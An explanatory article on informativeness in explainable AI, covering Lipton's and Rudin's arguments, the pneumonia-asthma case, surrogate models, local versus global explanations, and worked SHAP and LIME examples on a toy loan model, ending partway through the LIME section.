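# Informativeness in Explainable AI: What an Explanation Tells Its User About a Model and Its Decisions

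## What does it mean for a model to be informative?

Informativeness is one of the goals of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A model or an explanation is informative to the degree that it gives a particular user useful information beyond the model's output. Researchers disagree about what that information should be about, and a fact that helps an engineer may not help a patient.

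### Models, black boxes and explanations

A model here is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its records of past loans include facts about each borrower, such as income, age and existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. The facts about the borrower are the model's input features. A training algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The bank can then run the function on a new applicant, and the output, such as a 12% chance of default, is the prediction. The bank uses a rule to turn this prediction into a decision, such as refusing everyone above 10%.

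Nothing in this procedure ensures that a person can follow the function. A black box is a model whose workings its user cannot see or follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes two kinds. Some functions are too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be. Others are proprietary, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS also takes more than 130 factors as input.

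One remedy is to build a transparent model, such as a short list of if-then rules, that is simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test: a person should be able to take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails this test, even though each branch is readable, and a compact neural network might come closer to passing.

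The other remedy keeps the black box and adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that the model itself or a separate procedure produces after training. A local explanation covers one decision on one input ("this application was refused because of two missed payments"), while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs it is meant for ("missed payments count for more than income"). People also explain themselves post hoc. Lipton points out that the process by which someone reaches a decision may be quite different from how they later justify it, and we still find the justification useful.

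### The training objective and the real purpose

Researchers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers on examples held back from training. This comparison doesn't require an explanation, so Lipton argues that people who ask for one must want something the comparison doesn't measure. He lists five such goals: trust, causality, transferability to new conditions, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

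Lipton lists informativeness among the goals of interpretability because training and use can have different aims. Training reduces error, but in many settings the model is used to inform a person, such as a doctor or a loan officer, who makes the decision. The prediction already gives that person some information, and Lipton asks whether some further procedure can get more out of the same model.

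For example, a PhD student might ask her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student can't combine the advisor's knowledge with her own, even if the choice is a good one. Suppose the advisor picked the conference because its reviewers like theory, and the student has just decided to cut her theorem. She could correct the recommendation if she knew the reason, but with only the name, she can just follow it or ignore it.

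Courts face a similar problem. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. A judge who does not know which factors went into the score cannot tell which ones to add. Decision theory measures this kind of usefulness as the value of information, which is the increase in expected payoff that the best possible decision-maker gets from a signal.

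Lipton also holds that an explanation can inform "even without shedding light on a model's inner workings". For example, a diagnostic model might support its diagnosis by pointing to similar past cases. The doctor learns nothing about how the model computes, but can judge whether those cases really resemble the current one. Sometimes the predictions are not the goal, and a researcher may train a model to predict a disease only to find out which patterns in the data go with it. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* states more plainly the hope that, by probing the patterns a model has extracted, people might learn more than its outputs convey.

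### The most cited goal

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, covers roughly 400 works and sorts the literature by what researchers hoped to gain from explainable models. It identifies nine goals, including informativeness, and notes that almost no two papers fully agree on which ones matter. The last column below counts the distinct works the survey lists under each goal.

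| Goal | What it asks for | Main audience | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information that connects the model's answer to the user's own decision | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | Knowing the model's limits well enough to reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Letting non-experts take part in developing the model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
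| Confidence | Stable and reliable behaviour | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Exposing bias | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Assurance that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 9 |
| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
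| Causality | Hints of cause and effect in the data | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Seeing what private data the model may have stored | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

The survey lists more than twice as many works under informativeness as under the next most common goal, and informativeness is the only goal it assigns to every audience. I would interpret the margin cautiously, because the label fits almost any method that extracts something from a model, and one work can count towards several goals.

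The survey's own definition is narrower than that. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that the problem a model solves is not the problem its user faces. Somebody has to relate the two problems, and for this purpose, they write, explainable models "should give information about the problem being tackled". In most of the papers they reviewed, however, the goal was information about the inner relations of the model. Their example is rule extraction, which derives a small set of readable rules from a complex model. Developers of such methods offer the rules as a simpler picture of what the model does internally. A clinician could learn from them exactly how a network sorts patients into high and low risk without learning anything new about the disease.

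### Three things to be informed about

That mismatch arises because information can be about the model in general, one decision, or the problem in the world. The loan model gives more weight to debt than to income, which is a fact about the model in general. A particular applicant fell short because of two missed payments, which is a fact about one decision. People who miss payments early in a loan tend to default later, which is a fact about borrowers and would hold even if the bank had never built a model.

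*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) makes nearly the same distinctions, defining interpretable machine learning as the search for understandable insights into the data, the learned model or the model's output. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes why a model produced a particular output from what kinds of output it tends to produce, and warns that the two questions call for different methods. Other authors base their definition on one object. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) aims to extract knowledge about relationships in the data, so its main object is the world. Rudin uses "explanation" for an understanding of how a model works rather than how the world works. Two researchers can therefore agree on everything a method outputs and still disagree about whether it is informative.

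In practice, an explanation can be informative about one of these objects and not another. If a program picked the doctor's similar past cases by searching the hospital's records, without consulting the diagnostic model, the doctor might learn a good deal about the illness from them but would learn nothing about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an explanation gives no evidence about the model in use if it depends only on the data and would have come out the same for any model.

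Using a model to learn about the world takes two steps, and either can fail. The model has to fit the relationships in the data, which Murdoch and colleagues call predictive accuracy, and the explanation has to capture what the model has learned, which they call descriptive accuracy. If the model fits the data poorly, even a perfect description of it gives the user bad information about the world.

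A well-known medical case involves all three objects. Lipton retells it from work by Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This pattern was correct information about the model, and it partly explained why an individual asthmatic patient received a lower risk score. Someone who took it as information about the disease would wrongly conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the data died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

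### Trust, causality and faithfulness

The pneumonia case also shows why informativeness and causality are separate goals. Supervised learning finds associations, and an unrecorded third factor can produce an association between two things that do not affect each other. An explanation that accurately reports such an association can still be useful, for instance by suggesting a hypothesis to test by experiment, but it does not establish what causes what.

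Informativeness is also different from trust. The discovery about asthma was highly informative, and it gave doctors good reason to trust the model less. Trust can also rise for no good reason. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (August 2026) cites studies of people working with AI in which explanations that did not suit their reader led to inappropriate reliance, even though the underlying evidence was technically correct. Lipton raises a problem with treating trust as the whole purpose of explanation. If trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a good enough accuracy record should provide it without any explanation.

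People most easily confuse informativeness with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Rudin gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone, and it would yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would match the outputs fairly well but misstate what the original model computes.

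An explanation should be faithful, but Günther and colleagues show that faithfulness is not enough. Their example is what they call the tautological explanation. If an applicant asks why the model gave them a 12% chance of default, the tautological explanation is "12%". This answer depends on the model, is specific to the applicant, and is accurate. It passes many of the usual tests for a good explanation, yet it is useless because the applicant already had the number. Günther and colleagues then give a formal definition, under which an explanation is informative only if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be.

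The same emptiness is harder to spot in ordinary language. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) studies short written justifications for answers to common-sense questions. One question was where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, and the answer was the refrigerator. The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" is a vacuous justification because it only combines the question with the answer. Chen and colleagues wrote such sentences as a baseline and ran two existing quality measures on them. Both gave quite high scores, because they checked whether a justification helps a second model arrive at the answer, and a sentence that contains the answer does. Their own measure, also called REV, counts only what a justification adds beyond the vacuous version. Its score is near zero for a restatement and below zero for a justification that points away from the answer.

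### Who is asking

Whether an explanation tells someone anything new depends on what they already know. Günther and colleagues find that an explanation is worthless to someone who knows enough about the model to have predicted it. They find that it can also be worthless to someone who knows too little, because so many different models would fit the explanation that they can conclude almost nothing from it.

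What counts as useful depends on what the person has to do. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort the people concerned into five classes:

- Users, such as doctors and loan officers, work with the outputs. They want a usable system and a sense of when to rely on it.
- Developers want to check that the system works as intended and to improve it.
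- Affected parties, such as patients, loan applicants and defendants, want fair and ethical treatment.
- Deployers, such as a hospital manager who buys a diagnostic tool, want staff to accept it and the law to permit it.
- Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable for mistakes.

Suppose the bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with 3,000 euros less debt. That explanation is close to ideal for her, but it tells a regulator who suspects discrimination very little. The regulator would rather know how the model treats thousands of applicants who differ only in where they live. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework of explanation methods, notes that even a transparent model may fail to meet a particular person's need. ISO (2025), the current international specification on the subject, likewise starts from the objectives of stakeholders.

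Langer and colleagues insist that the information an explanation method yields must produce understanding before it can serve what a person wants. Much of the field skips this step. Even with understanding, the explanation may serve only part of what the person wants. For example, a good explanation can let an applicant find out whether a system is fair, but it does not make the system fair.

They also found little evidence that explainable AI meets people's needs. They gathered more than 100 publications that recommend it for this purpose, and most simply assert the benefit. For well-calibrated trust in a system, 67 sources make the claim without investigating it. Eleven studied it. Two of these found support, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

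A more direct approach is to ask people what they would do with an explanation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. Each doctor imagined using an AI recommendation to help choose a drug dose for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. Each teacher imagined placing students in courses of different levels. The participants looked at a screen mock-up and said what they would want to know and what they would do with that information. Mansi and colleagues identified 12 categories of information and 60 kinds of action from the transcripts.

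Participants took 2,190 mental actions (understanding something, comparing, setting expectations, thinking of an alternative treatment), compared with 270 actions in the outside world, such as phoning a pharmacist, and 200 within the AI system. The mental share is high partly because changes of belief were counted as actions, but it fits Lipton's picture of a model that informs a person who makes the decision.

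Participants most often wanted cross-references to sources they already trusted, rather than information about the model, so that they could check the recommendation. The doctors wanted references to medical databases and practice guidelines, and the teachers wanted references to state standards. Other requests concerned people. One doctor said that a pain specialist rejecting the AI's advice would carry a different weight from a third-year resident rejecting it.

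Mansi and colleagues call their study formative, and with fourteen participants and two invented scenarios, it cannot establish what professionals need. The mock-up also included a search bar linked to research papers and teaching standards, which probably made participants think of references more often. Still, participants asked about the model's variables, data and accuracy, and they found the answers most helpful when they could connect them to a choice. One teacher did not know what to make of a 95% accuracy figure and wanted to know what would happen to the other 5%.

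## How does understanding a whole model differ from explaining one decision?

Local and global explanations differ in how many inputs they have to be right about. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, treat an explanation as a simple model that closely imitates the black box over some region of the possible inputs. For a global explanation, that region is every input the black box will receive in use, while for a local explanation it is one input or a small neighbourhood around it, such as one loan applicant and the people who differ from her in a detail or two. A local explanation can be false outside its region and still be good, but a reader often can't see where the region ends.

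### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank's model uses only two yes/no facts about an applicant: whether she has a steady income and whether she has a clean repayment record. The model gives her a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above. These facts allow four kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a small table.

| Steady income | Clean record | Score | Decision |
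|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | Refused |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Approved |

This table is a complete global explanation, and the rule behind the decisions is short: an applicant needs both.

The statement "a clean record would have got you the loan" is true of the applicant who has only a steady income, because a clean record would have raised her score from 0.3 to 0.8, but false of the applicant who has neither, whose score would have risen only from 0.1 to 0.2.

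Neither applicant can work out the general rule from this. The one with a steady income might conclude that the bank considers records and ignores income, which would fit her own case. The one with neither a steady income nor a clean record knows that a clean record alone would not have helped, but that would also be true at a bank that looks only at income or one that refuses everybody.

The bank could give the applicant with neither a longer answer, telling him that he needed both and that one alone would not have been enough. In this toy model, that answer is the whole rule, but only because it covers all three other kinds of applicant. With 20 yes/no facts, there would be more than a million kinds, and an explanation of one refusal could cover very few of them.

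The scores also show that the value of a clean record depends on income. A clean record adds 0.1 for an applicant without a steady income and 0.5 for an applicant with one, and methods that give each input a single number for one applicant need some way to handle that difference. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If the model had no interactions, a clean record would add the same amount to everyone's score, and much of what one applicant learned would apply to the next. Interactions are a large part of the reason that local and global explanations differ.

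### Three levels of transparency

Nobody can write out such a table for a realistic model, so understanding the whole model depends on its form. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent.

Simulatability, the strict test from the previous section, requires that a person can work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can be very different. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions, and each answer determines the next question. A tree that asks every applicant ten questions can have 1,024 endpoints. Anyone can follow one applicant's ten answers, which fully explain her decision, but nobody can keep a thousand paths in mind and say what the tree does overall.

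A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With thousands of inputs, even a single prediction takes thousands of steps, so people can follow neither the whole model nor one of its decisions. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

Decomposability requires only that each input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself. A long linear model with recognisable inputs can meet this requirement, and so can a huge decision tree if each question is as plain as "is the patient's diastolic blood pressure over 150?". But Lipton warns that a readable weight can still mislead, because it depends on the model's other inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably the people most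 at risk from flu are also more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination gets a positive weight when the model leaves those risk factors out.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training will provably reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton notes that deep learning offers no such guarantee. The guarantee matters to an engineer who has to retrain a model every month without supervision, but it is of little use to a refused applicant.

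A model may gain one kind of transparency by giving up another. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of a neural network, and a reader may not know what those inputs stand for. Neural networks usually take raw, recognisable inputs, but people can't follow how the network processes them.

### Reading a model curve by curve

Additive models keep every part readable while allowing more complicated shapes than a linear model does. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied them to two hospital problems. The general form is:

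score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is an input feature, and each f is a curve that the training algorithm learns from the data. The curve for age, for instance, gives the points that a patient's age adds to or subtracts from her score. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then turns the total score into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of −2.2 means about 10%, and every extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Logistic regression, an older and very common method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

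To understand such a model, a reader looks at its curves one at a time. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A value above zero therefore raises the predicted risk relative to the baseline, and an expert can delete a curve without changing the model's average score.

A purely additive model can't represent interactions. In the loan example, an additive model working directly on the scores would match the first three rows of the table if it started at 0.1, added 0.2 for a steady income and added 0.1 for a clean record. But an applicant with both would then score 0.4, and the bank would refuse everyone. Caruana and colleagues solve this by adding terms for selected pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can view as a heat map. One extra term worth 0.4 for applicants with both would reproduce the table exactly.

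Caruana and colleagues' first model predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The data cover 14,199 patients and 46 input features, and the model has 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Their model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.846 for random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here.

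The curve for age showed no change in risk below 50, then a steep rise from the late sixties until about 86. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which seemed odd until Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had entered a zero for every patient with a normal heart rate, 91% of the total. A doctor looking at the explanation for one patient would have had little chance of noticing this.

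Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they ranked the model's 4,456 terms by how much each contributed to that patient's score, rather than trying to read them all. Two of the patients had almost the same predicted chance of returning, about 93%, for different reasons. The four largest terms for one patient were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year, while the largest terms for the other were drugs used in cancer treatment.

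Caruana and colleagues say people can fully understand this model's predictions, both for each patient and for the model as a whole. This is plausible for individual patients, since they report that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for each one. But their claim about the whole model is hard to reconcile with Lipton's test, because nobody can hold 4,456 terms in mind. Although each term is readable, in practice people have to understand the model one patient at a time.

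### The asthma rule

This pneumonia model is the one from the previous section that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Researchers first found the pattern in the 1990s, while training several models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read, and one of those rules linked asthma to lower risk.

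Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers showed this rule to the doctors on the project, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for someone with pneumonia, so they treated these patients aggressively and immediately, sometimes in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

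The model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment. The 46 features in the 2015 data describe a patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the treatment that followed. The model therefore linked asthma to the lower risk that intensive care had produced. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate.

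The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on real patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

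Two decades later, their caution looked justified. In the additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Caruana later added heart disease to these conditions. None of these patterns had appeared in the rules from the 1990s. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned them too. That is likely, but it remains an inference because nobody had read the network itself. Reading one model shows patterns in the data, but another model trained on the same data may not have learned them.

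A good explanation of the model's prediction for an asthmatic patient would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But to discover the asthma rule this way, somebody would have had to choose an asthmatic patient, notice the direction of the effect and suspect that it held for others. Someone who reads through the model's curves comes across the effect of asthma regardless of which patients she has in mind.

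With an additive model, an expert can remove the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns against deleting asthma from the data before training, because the model could probably recognise many of the same patients from related features, such as wheezing, and the pattern would then be harder to see. He also points out that the rule that asthma lowers risk is wrong only for some purposes, such as deciding whom a hospital should admit. An insurer that wants to predict how many patients will die under ordinary care should keep it.

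### Surrogates, extracted rules and collected explanations

Often the model in use is a black box that nobody plans to replace. One way to explain the whole model is to fit a surrogate. A researcher runs the black box on a large set of inputs and records the outputs, then trains a simple model to reproduce those outputs instead of the real outcomes. If the simple model is a set of rules, the procedure is a form of rule extraction.

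Fossemò and colleagues explained neural networks that had learned people's preferences among recipes from an Italian cooking website. They ran each network on a sample of cases and passed the outputs to a program that searches for logical rules. Each rule carries a penalty, so the rules show what counts against a recipe and by how much. The same procedure can give a global or a local explanation, depending on whether the rules have to fit the network everywhere or only near one case. Computing time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so Fossemò and colleagues compressed the features before the search.

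Another way to understand a whole model is to combine many local explanations. In the loan example, someone who knew what each refused applicant would have needed for approval could reconstruct the whole table. But summarising the explanations can mislead. The average effect of a clean record would be somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and would not be correct for any applicant.

*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) keeps the individual explanations separate instead of averaging them. It explains a neural network that classifies photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. For each photograph, a local method finds a minimal set of objects that is enough for the network to give its answer. The global explanation for "bedroom" is the list of all such sets, joined by "or". *ExplainReduce* (2025) also generates global explanations from many local ones.

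The list can contain thousands of rules, so it has the same problem as the large decision tree. Vasu and Mangannavar accept that nobody will read it, so they store the explanations in a database and use a language model to translate ordinary questions, such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall, into database queries. On 500 test questions, most of the models they had trained for this task retrieved the right result about 95% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple pattern-matching program. These tests measured whether the system looked up the right records, but not whether it helped anyone understand the scene classifier better.

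### Can a surrogate be wrong and still informative?

Rudin objects to surrogates on principle. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, the bank or hospital could use it and discard the black box. Any surrogate worth keeping alongside the black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Users don't know which tenth, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

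The loan example shows how bad a surrogate with 90% agreement can be. If only one applicant in ten has both a steady income and a clean record, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the model on 90% of applicants. But it is wrong about every applicant the model approves, and it doesn't show what an applicant needs to be approved.

A surrogate can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons, as in the previous section's example of predicting re-arrest from race. Rudin suspects this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She proposes calling such surrogates "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

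One reply to Rudin is that a false model can give real understanding, a view widely accepted in the philosophy of science. The ideal gas law rests on the false assumption that gas molecules have no effect on each other, and physicists have more accurate equations. Yet a student who learns the law understands something about why the pressure in a sealed container rises when it heats up. The simplification even adds information, because the law's success shows that the forces between molecules hardly matter under ordinary conditions.

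On this view, a surrogate is an idealised model of a black box. For example, one network distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. A simple linear surrogate, fitted around individual photographs, showed that the network was relying on snow in the background. The surrogate's calculations were nothing like the network's, and it would have failed on very different photographs, but the developers still learned something true and important. Defenders of this position accept that the surrogate has to be highly faithful within its region, but deny that it has to be perfect or work in the same way as the original.

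I think this reply refutes the claim that an imperfect surrogate can't explain anything. It also distinguishes a useful simplification from a distortion by whether the simplified model correctly identifies which factors make a difference. If a model doesn't take race as an input, changing a defendant's race in the data while holding everything else fixed won't change the model's output. A surrogate that attributes the prediction to race is therefore mistaken, however often it agrees with the model.

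The comparison with physics is also weaker because physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, while the user of a surrogate usually doesn't know when the surrogate does. This is Rudin's complaint about the unknown tenth. How much it matters depends on whether the user can check the explanation. A developer who suspects that a network relies on snow can test it on photographs of wolves without snow, but a judge with one defendant and one explanation has no comparable check. Rudin prefers to avoid the problem by using a transparent model from the start. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

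### What people make of local and global explanations

A direct test would give one group local explanations, another global explanations and a third both, then measure what each group understood. None of the following studies from 2025 and 2026 did exactly this, so the evidence on which kind is better is indirect.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies in which people used AI to analyse data. Almost all the studies of explanations included local ones, because people need them to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. The results were mixed on whether global information also helps. In some studies, describing the model's training data and known biases increased trust and made people less likely to accept bad advice. In others, adding such descriptions, or a ranking of the model's most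 important features, had no effect. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that expertise explains part of the difference. A doctor can often judge a case from the patient's data without help, and is more interested in how the model works overall.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to assess explanations with European data protection law in mind. The explanations included two versions of SHAP, a popular method that gives each input feature a share of the output. Most participants found the local version at least somewhat helpful, while some found the global version completely unhelpful. However, the question was how well they understood *the decision*, which a global explanation isn't designed to explain. Some participants wanted local and global explanations together, and one wanted only local ones.

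Other studies used both kinds of explanation without separating their effects. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) gave 96 people only the accuracy figures of some image classifiers. Another 100 people also saw individual examples and a map of where each classifier was uncertain across the whole dataset. The map and the examples always appeared together, so the comparison can't show which of them made a difference.

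In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained various models, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the gain was about the same for local and global charts. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models correctly.

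There is some evidence that a local explanation works better when it covers a wider region. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the output, in a task about house prices. Some participants saw explanations with a single alternative value, and others saw explanations with a range of values. All of them then had to guess the AI's prediction for a house without seeing an explanation. Only the explanations with ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and trust, compared with a control group.

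*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people apply local explanations too broadly. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations included curves showing how one applicant's score would change if one of his features changed and the others stayed the same. The participants read these curves correctly, but when asked to predict a second applicant's score, all nine assumed that the first applicant's curves applied to him too.

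For an additive model, that assumption would have been reasonable, because each feature has one curve that applies to everyone. In a neural network, a feature's effect can differ from person to person. Even in the two-input loan model, a clean record raises one applicant from 0.3 to 0.8 and another only from 0.1 to 0.2. The participants couldn't know which kind of model they had, and they saw no warning on the screen that it mattered.

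Giving users more explanations did not reliably help. Xuan and colleagues showed participants three kinds of local explanation side by side, and participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. The participants could then put questions to a chatbot that supplied further explanations. One of them looked at a global ranking of features after a local one, could not see why the two differed, and said, "This is very confusing". Nobody had mentioned that the global ranking described the whole model while the local one described a single decision.

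Nine interviews are too few to show how common a mistake is. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when a question goes beyond what the current explanation can support, and explains why, before offering a more suitable explanation. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support.

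## How do methods for explaining one decision work, and what does each one tell you?

People often read too much into a local explanation because they mistake which question it answers. An applicant who asks why they were refused a loan might mean "what lowered my score?" or "what would have got me the loan?", and the answers can differ. The two-input loan model is small enough that we can apply the common methods to it by hand.

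The applicant in this section has a steady income but no clean repayment record, so she scores 0.3, below the 0.5 she needs. An applicant with neither would score 0.1, one with only a clean record would score 0.2, and one with both would score 0.8.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method that gives each input feature a share of the model's output. It adapts a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the winnings change when they join. A player's share is the average of these credits over all possible joining orders. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output.

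Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP needs a stand-in for features that have not joined yet. The value function v(S) provides it. For a set S of features, v(S) is the average score over applicants who share her values for those features. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the values are:

- v(nothing) = 0.35, the average over everyone
- v(income) = 0.55, the average of 0.3 and 0.8
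- v(record) = 0.20, the average of 0.1 and 0.3
- v(income and record) = 0.30, her own score

If income comes first, it raises the value from 0.35 to 0.55, a contribution of +0.20, and her record then lowers it to 0.30, a contribution of −0.25. If the record comes first, it contributes −0.15 and income contributes +0.10. Averaging the two orders gives +0.15 for income and −0.20 for the record. These add up to −0.05, the difference between her score of 0.30 and the average of 0.35.

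With n features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. This fraction is one half for each set when there are two features. With 20 features, the sum has more than 500,000 terms for each feature, so software usually estimates it from a sample. A fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

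Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values have three properties at once: they add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's Shapley value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. This is a good argument for the formula, but it doesn't determine which value function to use.

SHAP therefore measures how each fact moved her score away from the average, and the result depends on the other applicants. If 90% of applicants have a clean record, half have a steady income, and the two are unrelated, the average score rises to 0.47. Income then gets +0.19 and her record gets −0.36, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

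When features are correlated, there are also two ways to calculate the averages. The conditional version uses only applicants who share her values, while the interventional version keeps her values and draws the remaining features from the whole population, even if the resulting combination is rare. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional way, but Günther and colleagues note that the most widely used software calculates the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate.

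Suppose that 40% of applicants have both a steady income and a clean record, 40% have neither, 10% have only the income, and 10% have only the record. Her income then gets +0.225 in the conditional version and +0.12 in the interventional version. The conditional number is higher because applicants with a steady income are also more likely to have a clean record. For the same reason, the conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses.

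A clean record would have added 0.5 to her score, so the attribution of −0.20 does not measure the effect of changing her record. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) found published applied papers that interpret attributions as effects of this kind. They say that no standard attribution method supports this interpretation without strong extra assumptions.

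### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate around one case. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble her. It then fits a linear model g to the black box's outputs f by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

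Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the applicant, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The weights of the fitted linear model are the explanation, and the user can limit the number of features to keep it readable.

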